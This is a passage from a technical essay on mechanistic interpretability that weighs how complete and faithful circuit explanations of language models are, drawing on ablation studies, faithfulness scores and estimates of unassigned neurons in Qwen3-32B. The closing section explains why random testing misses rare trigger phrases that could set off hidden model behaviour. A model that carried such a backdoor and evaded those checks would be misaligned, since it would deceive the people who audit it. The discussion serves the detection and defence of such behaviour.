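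They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it looked better by that measure. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

### Behavioural completeness without an explanation

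A circuit with unassigned parts can satisfy the criterion because the criterion doesn't require parts to have roles. In the extreme case where the circuit is the whole model ($C = M$), the two terms are identical for every $K$, so the circuit is perfectly complete even though it doesn't explain how the model works.

Explanatory completeness also requires a description of what each part contributes. Wang and colleagues labelled all 26 heads but said they did not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads or the effect of the MLP layers.

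*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets a higher standard, under which a full explanation is an algorithm that could produce the model's output by itself. The paper's diagrams show how strongly one parameter subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues call their own explanations incomplete because nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams without running the model. The explanations would still be incomplete if every subcomponent had a clear label.

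### A circuit for learning labels from examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, built a much larger circuit than the one for Mary and John. Each of their prompts lists several sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after complaints, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The *margin* is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. At a margin of 1 nat, the model assigns the right label about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one.

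In their account, some heads store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. Heads called *readers* compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the matching labels. Other heads, called *brakes*, make the model less likely to predict the most recent label.

To test whether the heads they had named were enough, Gao and Gao replaced the output of every other head at the final position, where the model answers. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

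The first test in Qwen3-4B replaced the heads that were not kept with their averages over ordinary text. With labels such as "zorp" and "quil", keeping the 67 named heads lowered the margin from +1.13 to −0.79 nats. Keeping a random set of the same size gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82, so the test did not distinguish the named heads from random ones. This is probably because replacing about a thousand heads with unusual values pushed the residual stream far from anything the later layers normally receive.

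They then took replacements from prompts of the same kind, with the same pair of labels, and added heads they had found by ablating one head at a time. The table shows how far the margin moved from its normal value when they used another prompt's outputs as replacements.

| Heads kept at the final position | "zorp"/"quil" (normally +1.14) | "foo"/"bar" (normally +0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.95 | −0.69 |
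| Random set of about 79 | −0.98 | −0.65 |
| 79 named heads | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| 189 named heads | +1.26 | +0.89 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, but the table's figures work out to 59% for "zorp" and "quil" and 49% for "foo" and "bar". Either way, the heads do much better than a random set but leave a large part of the behaviour unaccounted for.

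The set of 189 adds heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words. It outperforms the intact model, and Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. By Wang and colleagues' measure, however, it is less faithful than the smaller circuit. The gap between circuit and model grew from 0.28 to 0.89 nats for one pair of labels and from 0.47 to 1.26 nats for the other.

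A circuit that outperforms its model has left out components that lower the model's performance. Here, those components are unnamed heads in the later layers that, on balance, make the model perform worse. Nobody has described these heads individually. Gao and Gao also checked that their groups of heads had similar effects on new prompts. This test is useful, but it differs from removing matching subsets from the circuit and the model.

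Small details of the replacement changed the result a great deal. In an earlier version of the test, the 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on "foo" and "bar". The replacement outputs came from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels, so they carried information about the right answer. After Gao and Gao corrected this, the same heads fell short of the intact model by 0.28 nats.

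### Eleven neurons in a model with specialised parts

Describing every part of a circuit is easier if the model's neurons are already specialised. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at any token. Using descriptions of these neurons written by a language model, texts that activate a neuron could be told from texts that don't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50% for guessing.

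After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. The researchers found a circuit of 11 neurons that preserves this prediction when they set all other neurons to zero. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others represent hunger or a named character, and others promote verbs such as "eat". When they set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

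The circuit's faithfulness was 0.95, so it gave "eat" 95% of the original probability, but the combined probability of all other words rose from 2% to about 7%. When the researchers removed the 11 neurons from the full model, "eat" kept 20% of its original probability, so the rest of the model also supports it. Part of this remaining probability may come from a general expectation about what people look for, since "eat" is a plausible word here even without the hunger. The score does not subtract such a baseline.

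Each of the main groups of neurons in this circuit has a readable description, but the circuit is still incomplete in the behavioural sense. It also covers only one prompt. The researchers searched for separate circuits for 15 other prompts, and 14 of these circuits reached the same faithfulness with 50 neurons or fewer.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If faithfulness is unreliable, researchers may base their explanation on the wrong circuit before they ask whether it is complete. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They called a circuit better if, on new prompts, it more often gave the same answer as the intact model or, for one task, a valid answer. They then checked whether the better circuit also scored as more faithful, measured by KL divergence.

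On four tasks in pretrained language models, researchers compared pairs of circuits found by each of four automated methods. Faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, the worse circuit usually scored only one or two percentage points lower on average. Rankings based on zero ablation could be far worse. On the greater-than task, with circuits that the researchers had made by editing a published one, these rankings placed the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, and it scored 25.5 points lower on average.

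Some disagreement is unavoidable, because KL divergence compares whole probability distributions while the measure of behaviour depends only on the chosen answer. That measure also depends on an intervention, since the excluded parts' outputs were replaced with outputs from other prompts. The better circuit in a pair is therefore not necessarily closer to the model's real mechanism. Switching to another common score doesn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between the automatically found circuits for these four tasks, the worse circuit did better on each of three scores.

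Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to *context distortion*. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and this may impair one circuit more than another for reasons unrelated to normal operation. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

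This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the errors. But the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so they had many chances to find one that reversed the ranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily a restoration can reverse any ranking.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extremely poor faithfulness scores on single prompts often came from division by a small number and not from a defect in the circuit. They define faithfulness as the change in the circuit's output between two prompts divided by the change in the model's. If the model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.88, the score is 1.1, close to the ideal of 1. If the model's output changes by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.10, the error is still 0.08 but the score is 5.

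### The argument from unassigned parts

The case that a circuit with unassigned parts cannot be complete goes like this:

1. A complete explanation describes every part that matters to the behaviour.
2. Some part that matters is unassigned.
3. No finer or wider unit would give that part's contribution a role.
4. The explanation is therefore incomplete.

The argument concerns explanatory completeness only. The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to challenge.

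Researchers have to choose a threshold for how large an effect must be before a part counts as mattering. If any effect is enough, almost every part of a model matters, and only the full set of weights could be a complete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the subcomponents they leave out are somewhat involved in the output, but they consider the omission worthwhile if the description becomes much shorter and still predicts almost every case of interest. The threshold also has to apply to groups, because parts that have little effect individually can have a larger one together. Gao and Gao ablated 640 heads in the first 20 layers one at a time, and 636 of them changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Removing all the unnamed heads in those layers at once reduced the margin by 0.29 nats with the labels "zorp" and "quil".

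A critic could also argue that the unassigned part doesn't matter and that the ablation caused its apparent effect. This is a serious possibility because of context distortion, in which the replacement value disrupts the part's neighbours. If that disruption causes all the damage, there may be no missing role to find. Researchers can check by trying several replacement values or by restoring the neighbours' normal inputs. But an unsuitable test can also hide a real effect, since self-repair can make an important part look useless.

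Sheng and Fu (2026) argue in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour. They compared circuits from two kinds of model trained to predict the next step of short formal proofs, a dense model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits shared most of their attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The overlap between connections was low throughout, and sometimes close to chance.

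An unassigned part may therefore appear in one extracted circuit and not in another that works just as well. The part can still be relevant. In the example with two identical circuits, either is enough, but the model uses both, so an explanation of the model has to include both.

The claim that no other unit would help is the hardest to defend. For finer units, a small model provides a clear counterexample. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary, dense MLP layer to imitate one of their sparse ones, and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse layer's specialised neurons. Someone who saw only the dense layer might have found no single role for any of its neurons, even though each combined neurons that were readable on their own. The researchers had put those readable units there, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it explains unassigned neurons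 in ordinary models.

Treating several heads as one unit can also help, because a group can have a describable effect even when each head has almost none alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao ablated 288 heads one at a time, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. They then removed 24 of the heads that had seemed to reduce the margin together, and it rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for a random set.

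Gao and Gao explain why such groups are necessary. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats from direct contributions requires at least seven heads ($1.3/0.2 = 6.5$). A search for a single responsible head would therefore fail even with perfect tools.

A label for the group, such as "reader", may describe what the heads have in common but not everything each one contributes. Gao and Gao removed 17 of 20 readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. When they then multiplied the output of the other three by four, the margin was still 0.46 nats below normal. They conclude that the removed heads carried information that the remaining three lacked.

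Failed attempts to find a unit in which the part's contribution has a role cannot prove that no such unit exists. But for most purposes it is enough that nobody has found one yet. Anyone who claims a complete explanation has to describe that role. Until someone does, the explanation is incomplete, though a complete one may still be possible.

### Ablating everything outside the circuit

Wang and colleagues' criterion involves removing parts from inside the circuit. Adversarial parameter decomposition has a similar requirement for the parts outside it. Ablating any combination of the subcomponents marked as unimportant for an input should leave the answer unchanged. If this held, researchers could safely omit any unassigned part among those subcomponents from the explanation for that input.

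It does not hold for the decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where longer adversarial searches found far more damaging combinations.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the model's normal predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

However, the damaging combinations may be unrelated to how the model normally works. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use somewhere, but only about 205 matter at a typical token, so the search can choose from thousands of others and line up many tiny effects that would otherwise cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't want complete robustness, which could rule out explanations that are good for every practical purpose. They suggest asking which ablations researchers might actually perform, and on which inputs, but leave open how much robustness is enough.

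### The unassigned neuron poles of Qwen3-32B

The published configuration of Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each. With two poles per neuron, the total is

$$64 \times 25{,}600 \times 2 = 3{,}276{,}800$$

If 2–4% of the poles are unassigned, that is between 65,536 and 131,072 poles, or between 1,024 and 2,048 per layer. Cammarata's estimate does not cover the model's 4,096 attention heads.

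Only some of these poles are relevant to any one token. inneratom-ai found that a related model, Qwen3-14B, needed about 187,000 neurons per token, or roughly 27% of its total. If Qwen3-32B needs a similar share, that is about 440,000 neurons, each with one active pole. Between 8,800 and 17,600 of those poles would be unassigned if unassigned poles are active as often as the others.

Smaller circuits are less likely to contain unassigned poles. If each of a circuit's $n$ poles independently has probability $q$ of being unassigned, the probability that all of them are assigned is $(1-q)^n$.

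| Poles in the circuit | Expected number unassigned | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 64% to 80% |
| 200 | 4 to 8 | 0.03% to 1.8% |
| 440,000 | 8,800 to 17,600 | effectively zero |

A circuit the size of the one for "eat" would usually be fully described, while one the size of Arora and colleagues' verb circuit almost never would. These estimates assume, for convenience, that whether one pole can be described doesn't depend on whether the others can. But the poles that researchers find hardest to describe may cluster in certain layers or on certain kinds of text, so some circuits would have none and others many.

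The unassigned 2–4% of poles could account for far less than 2–4% of the model's behaviour if most of them have weak effects, or far more if they are hard to describe because they take part in many behaviours. Researchers could test this by setting all the unassigned poles to their average activations at once and comparing the damage with that from doing the same to equally large random sets of assigned poles.

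### Bounding the leftover effect

A bound can sometimes do the work of a description. Researchers may not need to know what the unassigned parts do if they can show that those parts never change the logit difference by more than, say, 0.1. If $U$ is the set of unassigned parts and $D$ is the set of inputs that the claim covers, they need a number $B$ such that

$$|F(M; x) - F(M \setminus U; x)| \le B \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D$$

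where $F(M; x)$ is now the logit difference on the single input $x$.

Measuring the parts one at a time does not reliably give their combined effect. When Gao and Gao ablated the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B separately, the effects on the margin with the labels "zorp" and "quil" summed to −0.01 nats. Removing the heads together reduced the margin by 0.36 nats. Summing the absolute effects would have covered this case, but not one in which two heads back each other up.

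Direct contributions to the output are easier to handle because they add up before the final normalisation. But, as with weak activations, guaranteeing a limit requires assuming that they all push the same way. For 10,000 poles of equal strength, this limit is a hundred times larger than the typical total with random signs, and it still excludes the poles' effects through later layers.

Some limits follow from the weights alone and hold for every possible input. In a model that uses the common RMS normalisation, the vectors that a head reads have length at most $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, once the learned scaling factors are included in the head's matrices. The attention shares are never negative and add up to one, so the head's output has length at most

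$$\sigma_1 \sqrt{d}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of its OV matrix. For Qwen3-32B, $d$ is 5,120, which makes the limit about 72 times $\sigma_1$. A head will usually write much less than this, and each later layer can amplify the change, so a guaranteed limit on the final answer soon becomes too loose to be useful. The figure of 0.2 nats per head that Gao and Gao report is much tighter, but it comes from measurements on their own prompts and covers only direct contributions.

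Ablating all the unassigned parts at once on a large sample gives a more realistic estimate. It measures their joint effect, including effects through later layers, but only for the chosen replacement values and the sampled inputs. An adversarial search is stricter, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a longer search may find something worse.

### New inputs and hidden behaviour

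Bounds that come from measurement can fail when the inputs change. Gao and Gao found this when they replaced arbitrary labels with ordinary words such as "animal" and "food". They separated the part of the margin that follows the examples in the prompt from the part that follows the words' meanings. With only the heads named so far, Qwen3-4B kept about a quarter of the part that follows the examples, and they had to add 110 heads to recover the rest. Those heads had attended in much the same way on prompts with arbitrary labels but had little effect there, so a researcher who measured them only on those prompts could have wrongly concluded that their effect was always small.

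Rephrasing a prompt can change the circuit. Wu and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts from several sentence templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They found the same dependence on templates in two other tasks and another small model, and training a model to use fewer connections did not clearly remove it. They argue that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in unlimited ways.

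That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Sheng and Fu found that two circuits can use many of the same heads but share few connections. Each new template might also add less to the total than the one before. But a circuit found with one set of templates does not necessarily cover the next set.

An incomplete circuit can still help researchers predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the model finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the researchers' account of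 the circuit did not cover.

Evidence about certain heads can show that a model uses them to copy a name, but ruling out hidden behaviour requires much more. Researchers need to know that nothing else in the model produces such behaviour, including on inputs they have never seen. Any unassigned part could produce it. Qwen3-32B has 65,536 unassigned poles by the lower estimate, more than 300 times the number of neurons in Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron verb circuit, so a small unassigned percentage is little reassurance.

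Random testing can't make up for the missing descriptions if the behaviour is rare. Suppose researchers ablate the unassigned parts on 3,000 random prompts and never see an important change. They can then be 95% confident that such changes occur on fewer than 0.1% of prompts from the same source. But if a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a million, the chance that the sample contains it is 0.3%. Someone who knows the phrase can use it every time, however rare it is in ordinary text.

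A narrower claim would be easier to defend. Researchers could record how strongly the unassigned parts activate on the tested prompts, and apply the bound only to later prompts that keep them within that range. This would catch a hidden behaviour that depends on an unusually strong activation, but not one that depends on a new combination of ordinary activations.
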